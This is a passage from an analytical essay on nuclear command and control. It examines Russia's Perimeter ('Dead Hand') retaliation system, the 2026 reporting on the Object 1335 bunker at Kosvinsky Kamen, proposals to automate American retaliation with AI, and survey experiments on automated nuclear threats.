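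Podvig's recent account and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describe the same basic sequence:

1. *Authorisation in advance.* The president permits the central command post or a reserve one to retaliate without a further order. This probably happens together with the preliminary command.
2. *Loss of contact.* The command system's equipment confirms that it can no longer reach the president.
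3. *Nuclear explosions.* Detectors, apparently including seismic ones, record nuclear explosions on national territory.
4. *The order.* Officers at the central or reserve post issue the launch order, using release codes that the post already holds.
5. *Transmission.* The order goes out over any links that still work. If Perimeter's command post receives it, the command missiles take off and broadcast the order and the codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.
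6. *Launch.* Surviving silo missiles that pick up the signal launch without their crews going through the usual procedures.

Later command missiles can also transmit launch orders to mobile regiments, submarines and bombers. The exiled businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, traces their development from a silo-based model to three mobile ones. The latest, Sirena-M, uses the Yars missile. The three missiles without warheads at Yurya are of this type. Korobushin said the silos for the older command missiles could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with a little over 100 for those of other land-based missiles.

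The reserve posts include aircraft, and in a crisis could also include trains. The Soviet Union began building two very strong underground posts in the Urals, one for the General Staff at Yamantau Mountain and one for the Strategic Missile Forces at Kosvinsky Kamen. These posts give an attacker more targets to destroy, but according to Podvig, none of them could order retaliation without the president's advance permission. An older Federation of American Scientists page suggests the General Staff might be physically able to order it without that permission.

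### What happens if an input is wrong

The rule for retaliating without the leaders can be written as

R = A ∧ L ∧ E ∧ O

where R is a valid launch order and ∧ means "and". A is the advance authorisation, L is the loss of contact, E is the detection of nuclear explosions, and O is the order from officers at a command post. All four must be true. Each can also be wrong in two ways:

| Input | True when it should be false | False when it should be true |
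|---|---|---|
| A: authorisation | The president responds to a false alarm. Nothing launches, but only L, E and O now stand in the way | The attack kills the president first, so surviving posts have no authority |
| L: loss of contact | A fault, jamming or sabotage cuts off a living president | The link works, but nobody able to give an order is at the other end |
| E: explosions | An earthquake or an accident sets off the detectors | The attack destroys the detectors, or uses no nuclear weapons |
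| O: order | Officers retaliate for something that was not an attack | Officers refuse, or die before they can act |

The rule is better at preventing a wrongful launch than at guaranteeing a justified one. An input that is wrongly true can't cause a launch unless the other three are also true, whereas a single input that is wrongly false blocks retaliation by this route. Reserve posts make L, E and O less likely to block it wrongly, because another post may have working detectors and living officers, but all the posts depend on A.

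If a missile launched in a surprise attack from a nearby submarine takes 15 minutes to arrive, a Russian president would have about five minutes, by the earlier estimate, to decide whether to give a preliminary command. The president could avoid this deadline by giving the command days in advance, when a crisis begins, but the other three inputs would then be the only safeguards for the whole crisis.

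How safe that is depends on how likely L and E are to fail together. Suppose that on any day of the crisis there is one chance in a thousand that the equipment wrongly reports a loss of contact, and the same chance that the detectors wrongly report nuclear explosions. If the two faults are independent, both will occur on the same day one time in a million. But some events could cause both, such as a very large accidental explosion near a communications centre. If one in ten of the false reports of lost contact came from such an event, the chance of both faults occurring on the same day would be one in 10,000, a hundred times as high.

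The published conditions also do not distinguish between explosions from an American attack, a Chinese attack or an accident with a Russian warhead. If a few nuclear weapons landed on Russian territory during a war, E would be true from then on. If the president had also given the authorisation, a communications failure would leave O as the only safeguard. The officers might know from other sources that the war had stopped or that the leaders were alive, which light and pressure detectors could not register.

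The rule would also fail against an attack with conventional weapons that killed Russia's leaders. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear weapons at Stanford University, thinks the Russian leadership fears that the United States could do to Putin what it did to Iran's leader, according to Charter97. Such an attack might cause no nuclear explosions, and the reserve posts could not then retaliate under the conditions described above. An attacker could not rely on avoiding retaliation, because the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff might survive, and Russia may have changed the conditions since Podvig's book appeared in 2001. But the arrangement is less suited to the attack Lewis describes than the name Dead Hand implies.

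### The automatic version and the 1985 document

Without O, the rule becomes R = A ∧ L ∧ E, and the system is automatic rather than automated. The president would still have to authorise it in advance, but after that nobody at the command post would have to act.

The original plan for Perimeter was a version of this with a timer. A leader could activate the system after the first signs of an attack and cancel the countdown if the alarm proved false. The designers rejected the plan because the order to cancel might not work.

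Some officials wanted retaliation to be fully automatic. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party Central Committee's defence industry department, complained in an internal document that a proposal for this was not getting enough attention. Under the proposal, as Khodorkovsky summarises it, the leaders would switch the system to automatic mode when nuclear war seemed imminent, and officially tell the adversary that they had done so. Podvig presumes they would have switched it on by giving the preliminary command at the start of the crisis, instead of waiting for a missile attack.

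The document is good evidence that automatic retaliation was not in operation when Belyakov wrote it, since he would be unlikely to complain that a system already on duty was being neglected. But it doesn't explain why his proposal went nowhere. The worry about the stop order in Podvig's book concerns the timer. It may also have counted against Belyakov's proposal, but that is a guess.

Korobushin gave a different account in 1992. He said that Russia had a system that would automatically launch all its remaining missiles even if every command centre and leader were gone. A combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the command missiles, so nobody would need to press a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set off the system, he replied that it was not on and Russia would activate it only in a crisis.

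Korobushin had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, so his testimony deserves some weight. However, Hines and colleagues printed a summary based on notes, not a transcript. According to the summary, the command missiles go into orbit, whereas in other accounts they fly over the missile fields. Korobushin also said that the forces' control system was meant to launch missiles as soon as sensors detected an attack, which contradicts Khromov's account of a plan to wait for explosions.

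Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command and control and was Bruce Blair's source on Perimeter, gave the more cautious account. He said the silo missiles would obey the command missiles automatically, but people in a protected post would decide whether to launch the command missiles. Podvig knows of no document showing that the Soviet system ever operated in a fully automatic mode.

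Korobushin may have been describing what the equipment could do, while Yarynich described how officers were supposed to use it, so their accounts are closer than they look. In 2006, Podvig wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'", in a passage quoted by The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. He was referring to the command missiles, which only carry an order. In 2026, he said that the ability to work automatically existed in the 1980s. That ability belongs to the wider command system, which determines whether an order is sent.

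### The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen

The question of automatic retaliation came up again on 26 September 2026, when the Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group founded by Khodorkovsky, published a joint investigation into Object 1335. Object 1335, code-named Grot, is a command bunker inside the mountain Kosvinsky Kamen in the northern Urals.

The journalists worked mainly from procurement records. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) describes how its staff collected more than two million documents from a public database in 2024, using computer scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus after the authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access. They also used satellite images and interviews with soldiers who had served at the site.

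The records show a very large building project. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead Hand’ nuclear command system* (2026), the Russian military ordered at least these quantities for Object 1335 between 2018 and August 2024:

| Item | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Steel | 22,000 tonnes |
| Cement | 56,500 tonnes |
| Electrical cable | about 600 km |
| Steel pipe | 170 km |
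| Ventilation units | 182 |
| Electrical substations | 21 |
| Heavy machines | 95 |

Some reports give other numbers. The Insider reports about 20,000 tonnes of steel and says the concrete could have covered 150,000 square metres. The New Voice of Ukraine quotes the same Danish engineering professor as saying 150,000 *cubic* metres. Cubic metres must be right, because 56,500 tonnes of cement in that volume comes to about 380 kilograms per cubic metre, a normal mix for strong concrete.

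The documents mention at least 24 underground spaces supplied with compressed air. The main entrance is about 2.5 kilometres from the emergency exits, and one former soldier said that staff could travel through the tunnels by bus. Satellite pictures appear to show six new entrances. Other orders included filters against radioactive dust, earthquake-resistant equipment and, in 2019, cooling machinery with a capacity of about 5 megawatts.

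None of these purchases reveals the rules for launching missiles, but the most useful document describes room for control and communications systems and permanent facilities for staff on combat duty. Russia therefore expected people to work in the bunker while it was operating. That fits the automated mode, in which officers give the order, but doesn't rule out the automatic one.

### General Khalin's claim

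The evidence linking the recent building work to Perimeter comes largely from retired officers. Major General Viktor Khalin helped develop the original system and led work on a new control element for it from 2005 to 2010. He has written about the upgrade in *Veteran Missileman*, a newspaper for former members of the missile forces. In one article he wrote that Russia could now retaliate "both in automated and in automatic mode". He also mentioned new mobile command posts and satellite links.

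The known history of the site comes from several kinds of evidence:

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Engineers draw up proposals for a backup command post of the missile forces and measure how well radio waves pass through the rock | Poster on the history of the unit that runs the site |
| 1982 | Construction begins | The same poster |
| May 2005 | Putin signs a secret decree on a new control element | Khalin |
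| By 2010 | Engineers test the new element and send it to the bunker | Press summaries of the investigation |
| 2018–2024 | Russia expands the bunker | Procurement records and satellite pictures |
| 2020 | Putin says that an "absolutely secure" command facility is nearly ready | His public remarks |
| 2022 | Work is under way to put Perimeter's automation on experimental combat duty | Khalin |
| 2023 | The facility goes on combat duty | Colonel Y. Andreyev, writing in 2025 |

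La Nouvelle Tribune's *Bunker nucléaire de Poutine* (2026) treats Putin's remark as a reference to this site. That is plausible, because the poster uses similar language, describing the original idea as a command post of "absolute" protection.

The evidence for the construction is strong, because thousands of orders agree with what satellites can photograph. The evidence for Andreyev's date is weaker, but the date is credible because it follows Khalin's report of trials a year earlier. Khalin is the only source for the automatic mode. He is in a position to know, but he has a motive to praise a system he helped to build, and a Russian general who advertises guaranteed retaliation may be writing partly for American readers. In 2026 he claimed that there was a "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike", but this doesn't show that the leadership plans to use that mode.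 By Khalin's account, as Khodorkovsky explains it, the leaders would first have to switch it on.

### Was anything reactivated?

Danwatch's headline says that Russia has "reactivated" the system. Lewis told Danwatch that the simplest explanation was that "the Russians are probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation", although he called this a bold claim. According to the Romanian news channel Digi24, Lewis says that sources he asked inside and outside Russia confirmed his suspicion. Andy Weber, who oversaw nuclear defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, agrees with Lewis and links the work to Putin's fear of decapitation.

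Podvig objects that "you cannot reactivate the Dead Hand since it has never been deactivated". He thinks the poster the Dossier Center found shows that the site has been operating for some time. He accepts that Russia has recently completed a major upgrade, which probably gave the bunker new capabilities, but sees no sign that its function has changed. He also does not think the work shows paranoia, because any nuclear force needs a command system that can survive an attack.

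Podvig has the better case on the word "reactivated". The claim that the bunker had gone dormant reflects what Western analysts believed, and the investigation's own evidence shows construction at the site continuing from 1982 to the present. Andreyev's statement that the facility went on combat duty in 2023 does not prove Danwatch right, because the older equipment could have stayed in service while engineers tested its replacement. Object 1335 is also only one of several reserve posts, so the others could still have ordered retaliation if it had closed for repairs.

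The extensive digging may simply be meant to protect the command post from American bombs, according to the Norwegian intelligence lecturer Tom Røseth. The United States has powerful bombs for destroying bunkers and used them against deep facilities in its war with Iran, so a command post built in the 1980s may need to be deeper and stronger. A leader who trusts the bunker to survive also has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Digi24 says the original design was partly meant to reduce this risk by letting the Kremlin hand the decision to the bunker and wait to see whether the attack was real.

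Podvig's larger objection, which he also raises about false alarms, is that the dangerous automation comes earlier, in assessing warning data and issuing the preliminary command. In terms of the rule above, he fears a wrong A more than the removal of O.

That argument is most convincing if the president gives the preliminary command only after sensors report an attack, because the president then has to decide within minutes, based on warning data. It is less convincing if the president gives the command early in a crisis. A would then be true for days without any false alarm, and only the officers in the bunker could notice that L or E was wrong. Whether they would be allowed to act on such doubts depends on their orders, which Russia has not published.

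Nobody quoted in these accounts, including Khalin, claims that Russia uses AI at Object 1335. The cooling machinery is not evidence of AI, because radio transmitters and ordinary computers also produce a lot of heat. An automatic mode does not require AI either. Fixed rules, which Soviet engineers could already write in the 1980s, can check whether a link has failed and whether several detectors have gone off. A trained program might be better at distinguishing a nuclear explosion from an earthquake, but it still could not identify the attacker.

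## Whether to make retaliation automatic

Belyakov's 1985 complaint shows that some Soviet officials wanted a system that would retaliate without a human order once the leaders had switched it on. There are two main arguments for such a system. The defensive argument is that a machine could respond to an attack that came too fast for the president to respond to. The coercive argument is that a nuclear threat is more believable if the leader who made it can no longer call it off.

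### Lowther and McGiffin's proposal

The best-known American version of the defensive argument is by Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, an article on the website *War on the Rocks*. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. New Russian and Chinese weapons shorten the time between the detection of an attack and its arrival.
2. A president may therefore be unable to order retaliation before the attack kills the leaders or cuts them off.
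3. An enemy who believes this may be tempted to strike, because deterrence depends on the enemy expecting retaliation.
4. A system based on AI could detect the attack and choose a response in time, while the other solutions have serious drawbacks.

They were less sure that the United States needed the machine than their title suggests. They wrote that it "may need" one, and that they mainly wanted people to take the shrinking decision time seriously.

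*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, their 2024 restatement in War on the Rocks, describes how the system would work. After an election, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would analyse warning data and show the president the stored choice that best fits the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that choice itself. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary that it was on.

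This goes further than the automatic version of the Soviet rule, which also required a loss of contact with the leaders and nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The American system would need only the president's advance authorisation and its own finding that an attack was under way, so it could fire while the president was alive and before anything had exploded.

### Has warning time shrunk?

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) disputes the claim about new weapons. The Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long distance, so it gives leaders more time. Its exact target is hard to predict, but officers would probably still know how many vehicles were coming. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can't reach the strategic headquarters in Nebraska, and an attack on naval bases would miss the submarines already at sea. Cruise missiles fired from submarines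 are a real danger to Washington, but have been for decades.

Lowther and McGiffin's most alarming figure is an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. At Mach 5, which is about 1.5 kilometres a second at high altitude, it would cover about 540 kilometres in that time. A missile fired from a ship or submarine off the coast could therefore reach Washington within six minutes, but not the missile silos far inland.

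The problem is old, as O'Brien says, but it persists. By the earlier estimate, the president already has no time to order a launch before a ballistic missile from a nearby submarine lands.

Automating retaliation would help less than it seems to, because a program can't respond to a stealthy missile that its sensors have missed. It also couldn't empty the silos within six minutes unless every other step were instantaneous, since in Blair's timeline detection takes one minute and the missiles need five to leave. But it could preserve the authority to retaliate, which doesn't have to be used within minutes.

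### Does deterrence need a fast response?

Michael Horowitz, who also worked on the automation-bias experiments, thinks speed matters less than having nuclear forces that can survive an attack. He told Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, that a country with a secure second strike can tolerate some loss of warning time because it can always retaliate. An enemy that destroyed Washington and every American silo would still have to fear the submarines at sea.

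Lowther and McGiffin reply that relying on a second strike means accepting a first strike and many American deaths. But launching automatically wouldn't stop warheads already on their way. If deterrence failed, those people would die under either arrangement, so the two should be judged by which makes an attack less likely.

The submarine argument has two weaknesses. Submarines may become easier to find, as McGuire fears, and their crews still need an order from someone. To help leaders survive and get orders through, O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup communication links and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. He also mentions the letter of last resort, a British practice in which the prime minister leaves sealed instructions on each missile submarine for use if the government has been destroyed.

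Like Lowther and McGiffin's stored choices, such a letter fixes the leader's decision in advance. But a submarine captain can spend days finding out what has happened before opening it.

Lowther and McGiffin considered a stronger second strike, for example with missiles moved by road and rail. They thought it would require radical changes to a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. Their other alternatives were to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or to place missiles near an enemy's borders so that it had equally little time to respond. Both seem more dangerous than the problem they are meant to solve, since an enemy with less time is more likely to act on a false alarm.

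### Could a machine get it right?

Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI is "no panacea", and that a program can't practise nuclear war the way it can practise the board game Go. O'Brien adds that a Go player can always see where the pieces are. In a war, the enemy would attack sensors and communications, and might have fed them false data beforehand. A program might start a war if it treated every gap in the data as a sign of attack, or miss a real attack if it ignored the gaps.

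Under the 2024 proposal, several differently designed algorithms would assess the same data to reduce errors, and a person would have to step in if they disagreed. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 5 percent chance of missing a real attack. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. In those cases the system would need a human decision, which it was supposed to make unnecessary. The three would also share sensors, so bad data could cause errors in all of them.

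The system would also have to identify the attacker. That is fairly easy for a missile launched from a Russian silo, but hard for a cruise missile launched at sea, one of the weapons that prompted the proposal.

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Even the improved false-alarm rate in the earlier example leaves about a 0.3 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day crisis. If a person decides how to respond, that alarm may lead only to a frightening phone call, but in automatic mode it could lead to a nuclear strike. Testing could not rule this out, because no current simulation captures the complexity of the whole command system in a real crisis, as the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out.

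In reply, Lowther and McGiffin point out that none of America's roughly three dozen accidents involving nuclear weapons since 1950 caused a nuclear explosion, which they credit to redundant safety features. But those features only had to prevent an explosion, while an automatic system must also fire reliably when the leaders are dead, and every added safeguard makes that less certain.

Their most useful idea is to have presidents go through the options in peacetime, which doesn't require automatic mode. This would help because presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises and would otherwise face their first decision without practice. However, storing their choices could introduce automation bias. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they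 told the researchers there had been other evidence when there had not.

### Russia's stronger motive

McGuire told ChinaTalk that the United States has little to gain from automating the order to fire, because it has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders and its crews train to carry out a valid order. He thinks Russia is different because its leaders "don't trust their people to use the weapon" and its military is less professional. An automated system might therefore be preferable for Russia, especially after a decapitation attack.

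Leaders' distrust of the silo crews only partly explains the known Russian design. The system bypasses those crews, but it leaves the order to officers in a bunker, who could also refuse. Geography and Russia's dependence on land-based missiles explain the design more convincingly, and they make Lowther and McGiffin's argument about time apply better to Moscow than to Washington. Even so, Soviet leaders responded to short warning mainly by authorising retaliation in advance and waiting for explosions.

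### A threat that cannot be withdrawn

According to the coercive argument, automating a launch makes a nuclear threat more believable. If Russia threatens a nuclear strike on Britain, Britain may assume that Russia is bluffing, because Britain has nuclear weapons too and carrying out the threat might destroy Russia. A machine, however, would follow its instructions whatever the consequences for Russia. If Britain knows that a machine controls the launch, the argument goes, it will back down.

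Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, took this logic to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a doomsday machine, a device connected to a computer and built to destroy all human life if an enemy crossed a stated line. The threat would be hard to doubt, but Kahn thought the machine was unacceptable because nobody could control it.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied commitment more generally. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schelling also described threats that "leave something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two climbers tied together. One climber can't credibly threaten to jump, but can move closer to the edge, which raises the risk that both will fall and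 may persuade the other to give in.

An automatic launcher can work in either way. If it is certain to fire when the enemy crosses the line, it resembles the missing steering wheel. If it might also malfunction, it resembles the climber at the edge. The distinction matters because a threat gives the target a reason to comply only if complying makes it safer. In simple terms, the target should back down if

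(p − a) × C > B

where p is the chance of a nuclear strike if it resists, a is the chance of one even if it complies, C is the damage from a strike, and B is the cost of giving in. Automation is supposed to raise p. If it raises a by as much, the target has no more reason to comply than before.

Some political scientists doubt that nuclear threats work except in self-defence. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that they work for other purposes. Sceptics cite, for example, the Kargil War of 1999, in which Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, which India did not. No country is known to have made an automated nuclear threat, so there are no known cases that could show whether automation would help.

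### The experiment with British MPs and citizens

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested the coercive argument by surveying two samples of the British public and one of members of parliament (MPs). Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

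In one version, Russia's military has orders to carry out the threat by normal means. In the other, AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version they have also confirmed that the system is on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support Britain crossing it.

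Each member of the public read only one of these versions, while the MPs read both in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat:

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | up 12.3 points | up | up 0.56 points, not significant |
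| Willingness to back down | up | no significant change | up; support for crossing the line fell by about 9 points |
| Estimated chance of accidental use | up more than 13 points | up | up 1.6 points, not significant |

In the first survey, 20 percent of the public "strongly opposed" crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was not. The wording was unusually strong, since it stated that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might have an override.

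The MPs' answers are harder to interpret because they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, yet were more willing to back down when a machine was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimate for the machine, or thought voters would more easily forgive them for giving in to one. The nine-point difference could also be due to chance. Its p-value is about 0.02, but the survey had three main measures. If automation had no effect on any of them and they were independent, at least one would still produce a result that strong about 6 percent of the time.

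Most MPs probably did not change their position. Nine percentage points is only about ten of the 117 MPs, although more may have moved in opposite directions. The average shift was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, the same as if 18 percent of the MPs had moved by one point and the rest had not moved. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz say that "large percentages" of MPs and the public kept their views (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). The public surveys can't show how many people would have changed their views because of automation, since no respondent saw both versions.

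Stating the nuclear threat openly had more effect on the MPs than automating it. All participants had first read a vaguer warning from Putin that didn't mention nuclear use. According to the 2025 preprint, moving from that warning to an explicit threat under human control shifted the MPs 0.39 points towards backing down, about twice the effect of automation.

The public's fear of accidents also weakens the coercive argument. In the first survey, automation raised respondents' estimates of p, the chance of a strike if NATO resisted, by about 12 points, and of a, the chance of a strike even if NATO complied, by about 13. On those figures, complying would reduce the risk to Britain no more under automation than if Putin made the decision himself. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might encourage a target to back down. That makes sense if backing down ends the crisis and Russia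 then switches the machine off, but the survey scenario didn't say that either would happen.

### Verification, bluffing and the off switch

In the experiment, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the machine was running. A real government would struggle to confirm this. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a state is very unlikely to show an enemy its source code, since the enemy might find a weakness. Even if it did, the enemy could not tell whether the same code was running in the bunker. A demonstration would prove that the system can launch a missile, but not that it is switched on. General Khalin's statements about Object 1335 are similarly hard to verify.

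Automatic retaliation cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know about it, as the adviser in the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) explains to the Soviet ambassador. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years, which suggests that its leaders valued it more as a way to retaliate than as a threat. The proposal Belyakov defended was closer to a threat, because it included telling the adversary.

The machine has less effect when people doubt that it exists. If automation adds 12.3 percentage points to the perceived chance of nuclear use when people are certain the machine exists, and the effect is proportional to belief, it would add only about three points when they think there is a one-in-four chance that it exists. The effect could be even smaller, since someone who suspects a lie about the machine may also doubt the rest of the threat.

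There is good reason to suspect that a leader who claims to have automated retaliation is lying. If the claim alone frightens the other side, the leader can get the benefit without building anything or risking an accident. Leaders also dislike giving up control, and New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that control over nuclear retaliation is presumably the last power they would hand to a computer, although it acknowledges the Soviet system as a possible exception.

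Schwartz and Horowitz think several things could make a government's claim to have automated retaliation more believable. A government that is losing a war may seem desperate enough to do it, and one that distrusts its officers has another reason to. Announcing it publicly would put the leader's reputation at stake, and spies or intercepted messages might support or contradict the claim. But the target could only be certain by crossing the line that is supposed to trigger retaliation, which it is afraid to do.

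They also argue that the target doesn't need to be certain, because even a modest chance of nuclear war may be enough to make it back down. That is also true of ordinary threats. The MPs saw a 38.5 percent chance that Putin would carry out a threat under human control, and on average they still leaned towards defending Estonia. A small additional chance from a machine that may not exist would probably not change many minds.

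An off switch would undermine the commitment even if the machine were real. If Putin can secretly turn the machine off, he still decides whether Russia commits suicide. NATO might expect him to turn it off once NATO aircraft took off, and he would have every reason to. A president could presumably also switch Lowther and McGiffin's system from automatic back to manual. That matters less for their purpose, because an enemy already has good reason to expect retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States.

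Removing the off switch would make the threat more credible, but Russia could then not stop the machine after a false alarm or a ceasefire. The Soviet timer's unreliable stop order would have been an advantage to a leader who wanted to make an irrevocable threat. A switch that takes a day to work would be a compromise, because it would bind the leader during the decisive hours but still let Russia shut the machine down later. The other side would have to believe that the delay was real, and it could not check that either.

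## Sending the launch order and protecting the network

The "always/never" conflict is easiest to measure in the launch order. The order must reach every unit meant to fire, and no crew must act on a false or mistaken order.

Suppose three separate channels connect a command post to a missile regiment. During an attack, each has a 90 percent chance of delivering a genuine order. Each also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a false order that passes the crew's checks. If the channels fail independently, the result depends on how many of them must agree before the crew acts:

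| Channels that must carry the order | Genuine order gets through | Crew accepts a false order |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 3 in 1,000 |
| At least two | 97.2% | 3 in a million |
| All three | 72.9% | 1 in a billion |

Requiring two channels protects only against faults in one of them. If an officer at headquarters sends a real order by mistake, as in the exercise Blair described, all three channels will carry it correctly and comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

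### The Russian path to the launcher

Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that the missile forces have permission to use nuclear weapons once they receive a code from at least two of the three Cheget terminals at the top of the Russian chain of command. This rule stops one official from starting a war alone, but it also blocks the order if only one of the three officials is alive and connected. Ryabikhin doesn't say whether one of the two codes must come from the president.

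Since December 2014 the General Staff has run the armed forces from the National Defence Command and Control Centre, part of which manages the nuclear forces. Orders go from there to the missile forces' underground command post at Vlasikha, where four shifts take turns on duty. Traditionally, orders then passed down through the missile armies and divisions to the regiments.

Newer equipment can bypass the middle of this chain. In 2013 the Defence Ministry announced a system that would send orders digitally "straight to the launch pad" from 2016, according to SatNews' *Russia—New Command System To Be In Place By 2016 (Comms)* (2013). Officials call it the fifth generation of automated combat control. Interfax's *RVSN to begin switching to automated combat control system in 2016* (2016) reports that factories were still testing it in March 2016, and that the ministry spoke only of fitting "elements"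 of it to modernised command centres and future missiles. The generations probably differ less than their numbering implies. Russia reportedly deployed the third in 2008 and began deploying the fourth in 2012, but an earlier commander of the missile forces, Nikolai Solovtsov, already claimed that the third could send a launch order directly to silos.

Sergei Karakayev, the current commander, has said that each fourth-generation system has three guaranteed communication links, according to DefenceTalk. In TASS's *Russian Strategic Missile Forces fully ready to perform missions*, he says that the control system "consistently demonstrates its reliability". In February 2026 the Defence Ministry's head of communications, Valery Tishkov, made a similar claim to RIA Novosti about the armed forces as a whole. Both men are responsible for the equipment they were praising. Three links would be a strength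 if they used different equipment and routes, because they would be less likely to fail together than three radios in one bunker.

A direct link removes points where an order can fail to get through. If an order has to pass through four relays and each works 98 percent of the time, it gets through about 92 percent of the time (0.98⁴), while a single link of the same quality would deliver it 98 percent of the time. But a direct link also bypasses the officers at those relays, who can notice that something is wrong, as nearly all of them did with the mistaken alert order of the 1970s.

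It is unclear whether the crew at the launcher still has to act when an order arrives this way. If it doesn't, the normal launch process would end much as Perimeter's does, with a signal that launches the missiles. That would matter more for human control than the change from analogue to digital.

### Changing targets from a distance

The same control system lets commanders change a missile's target remotely. Karakayev said in December 2015 that his troops had received equipment to retarget missiles promptly, and that it would start to enter service in 2016 (Defense Mirror, *Russia Develops Automated Retargeting Control System For ICBMs*, 2015). A source in the General Staff told TASS that retargeting would happen immediately before launch, if a sudden need arose to strike targets outside the plan (reposted by Equipo Nizkor as *Russian Strategic Missile Force new control system to retarget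 missiles instantly*, 2015).

The TASS version is more believable than Ryabikhin's stronger claim that the new system can retarget Topol-M, Yars and the submarine-launched Bulava in flight. A ballistic missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, after which its warheads coast, so there would be little time to send a correction. An enemy could also try to interfere with instructions sent to a missile in flight.

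Retargeting is most useful to a country that has already been attacked. Commanders who had lost half their missiles could aim the rest at the most important targets. Ordinary planning software can match missiles to targets, though a machine-learning program might do it slightly faster.

A genuine launch order could carry the wrong target. A code can prove who sent the order but not that its coordinates are right, and a launch crew has no way of knowing what the president meant to hit. If software changes the target list after the president has approved a plan, someone at the command post has to check the list against the plan before the order goes out.

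### The American path and its replacement

In the United States, the order travels as an Emergency Action Message, a coded instruction that crews decode and check against codes they already hold. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the routes it can take, including radio links from the ground to aircraft, protected satellites, and very low frequency radio for submerged submarines. An E-6B aircraft can transmit the very low frequency signal through a long trailing wire. Its crew can also launch the silo missiles by radio if the ground centres are gone. The senior officer on board may then direct nuclear operations, under classified procedures for passing on authority.

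Much of this equipment is old, and the Pentagon is replacing nearly all of it. According to Cortino and Murphy, the Navy expects its E-130J to take over from the E-6B in the late 2020s. The Air Force's E-4C, a flying command post for the president, should follow in the mid to late 2030s. New satellites called Evolved Strategic SATCOM will replace the current protected satellites, and the Air Force is replacing the equipment that lets aircraft crews launch missiles from silos.

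Cortino and Murphy write that every part of the programme is over budget and behind schedule, but they give no totals. Hays cites a $13 billion contract from April 2024 for the aircraft that will become the E-4C, though this is not an audited estimate of their final cost. The first of the new missile-warning satellites has been delayed to 2026.

Divided responsibility is one cause. The head of Strategic Command has been in charge of the whole NC3 enterprise since 2018, but Hays thinks too many duties remain with other organisations. The parts also have to arrive in the right order. In 2022 Frank Calvelli, then the Air Force's head of space acquisition, wrote that ground systems should be ready no later than the satellites they serve, since a satellite is of little use if nobody on the ground can process its data.

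Delays in replacing the network also prolong a security risk. Hays expects some of the worst cyber weaknesses where old equipment connects to new, and the network will contain both until the replacement is finished.

### The reliability of launch crews

In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that in 27 months he had not once lost contact with the nuclear forces. He added that he "really can't effectively explain that". Hayes (2026) quotes him in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, which is about a June 2020 Strategic Command instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems. The Nautilus Institute, which Peter Hayes directs, obtained the instruction under the Freedom of Information Act. (Hayes is not the Peter Hays cited above.)

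The instruction defines "command and control procedures reliability", or CCP, as the probability that crews receive a valid message and do everything needed to commit a weapon within the time limit. The limit covers the time from the transmission of the message to the release of the weapon, including decoding, authentication and unlocking.

Planners use a different formula to estimate whether a weapon will arrive at its target:

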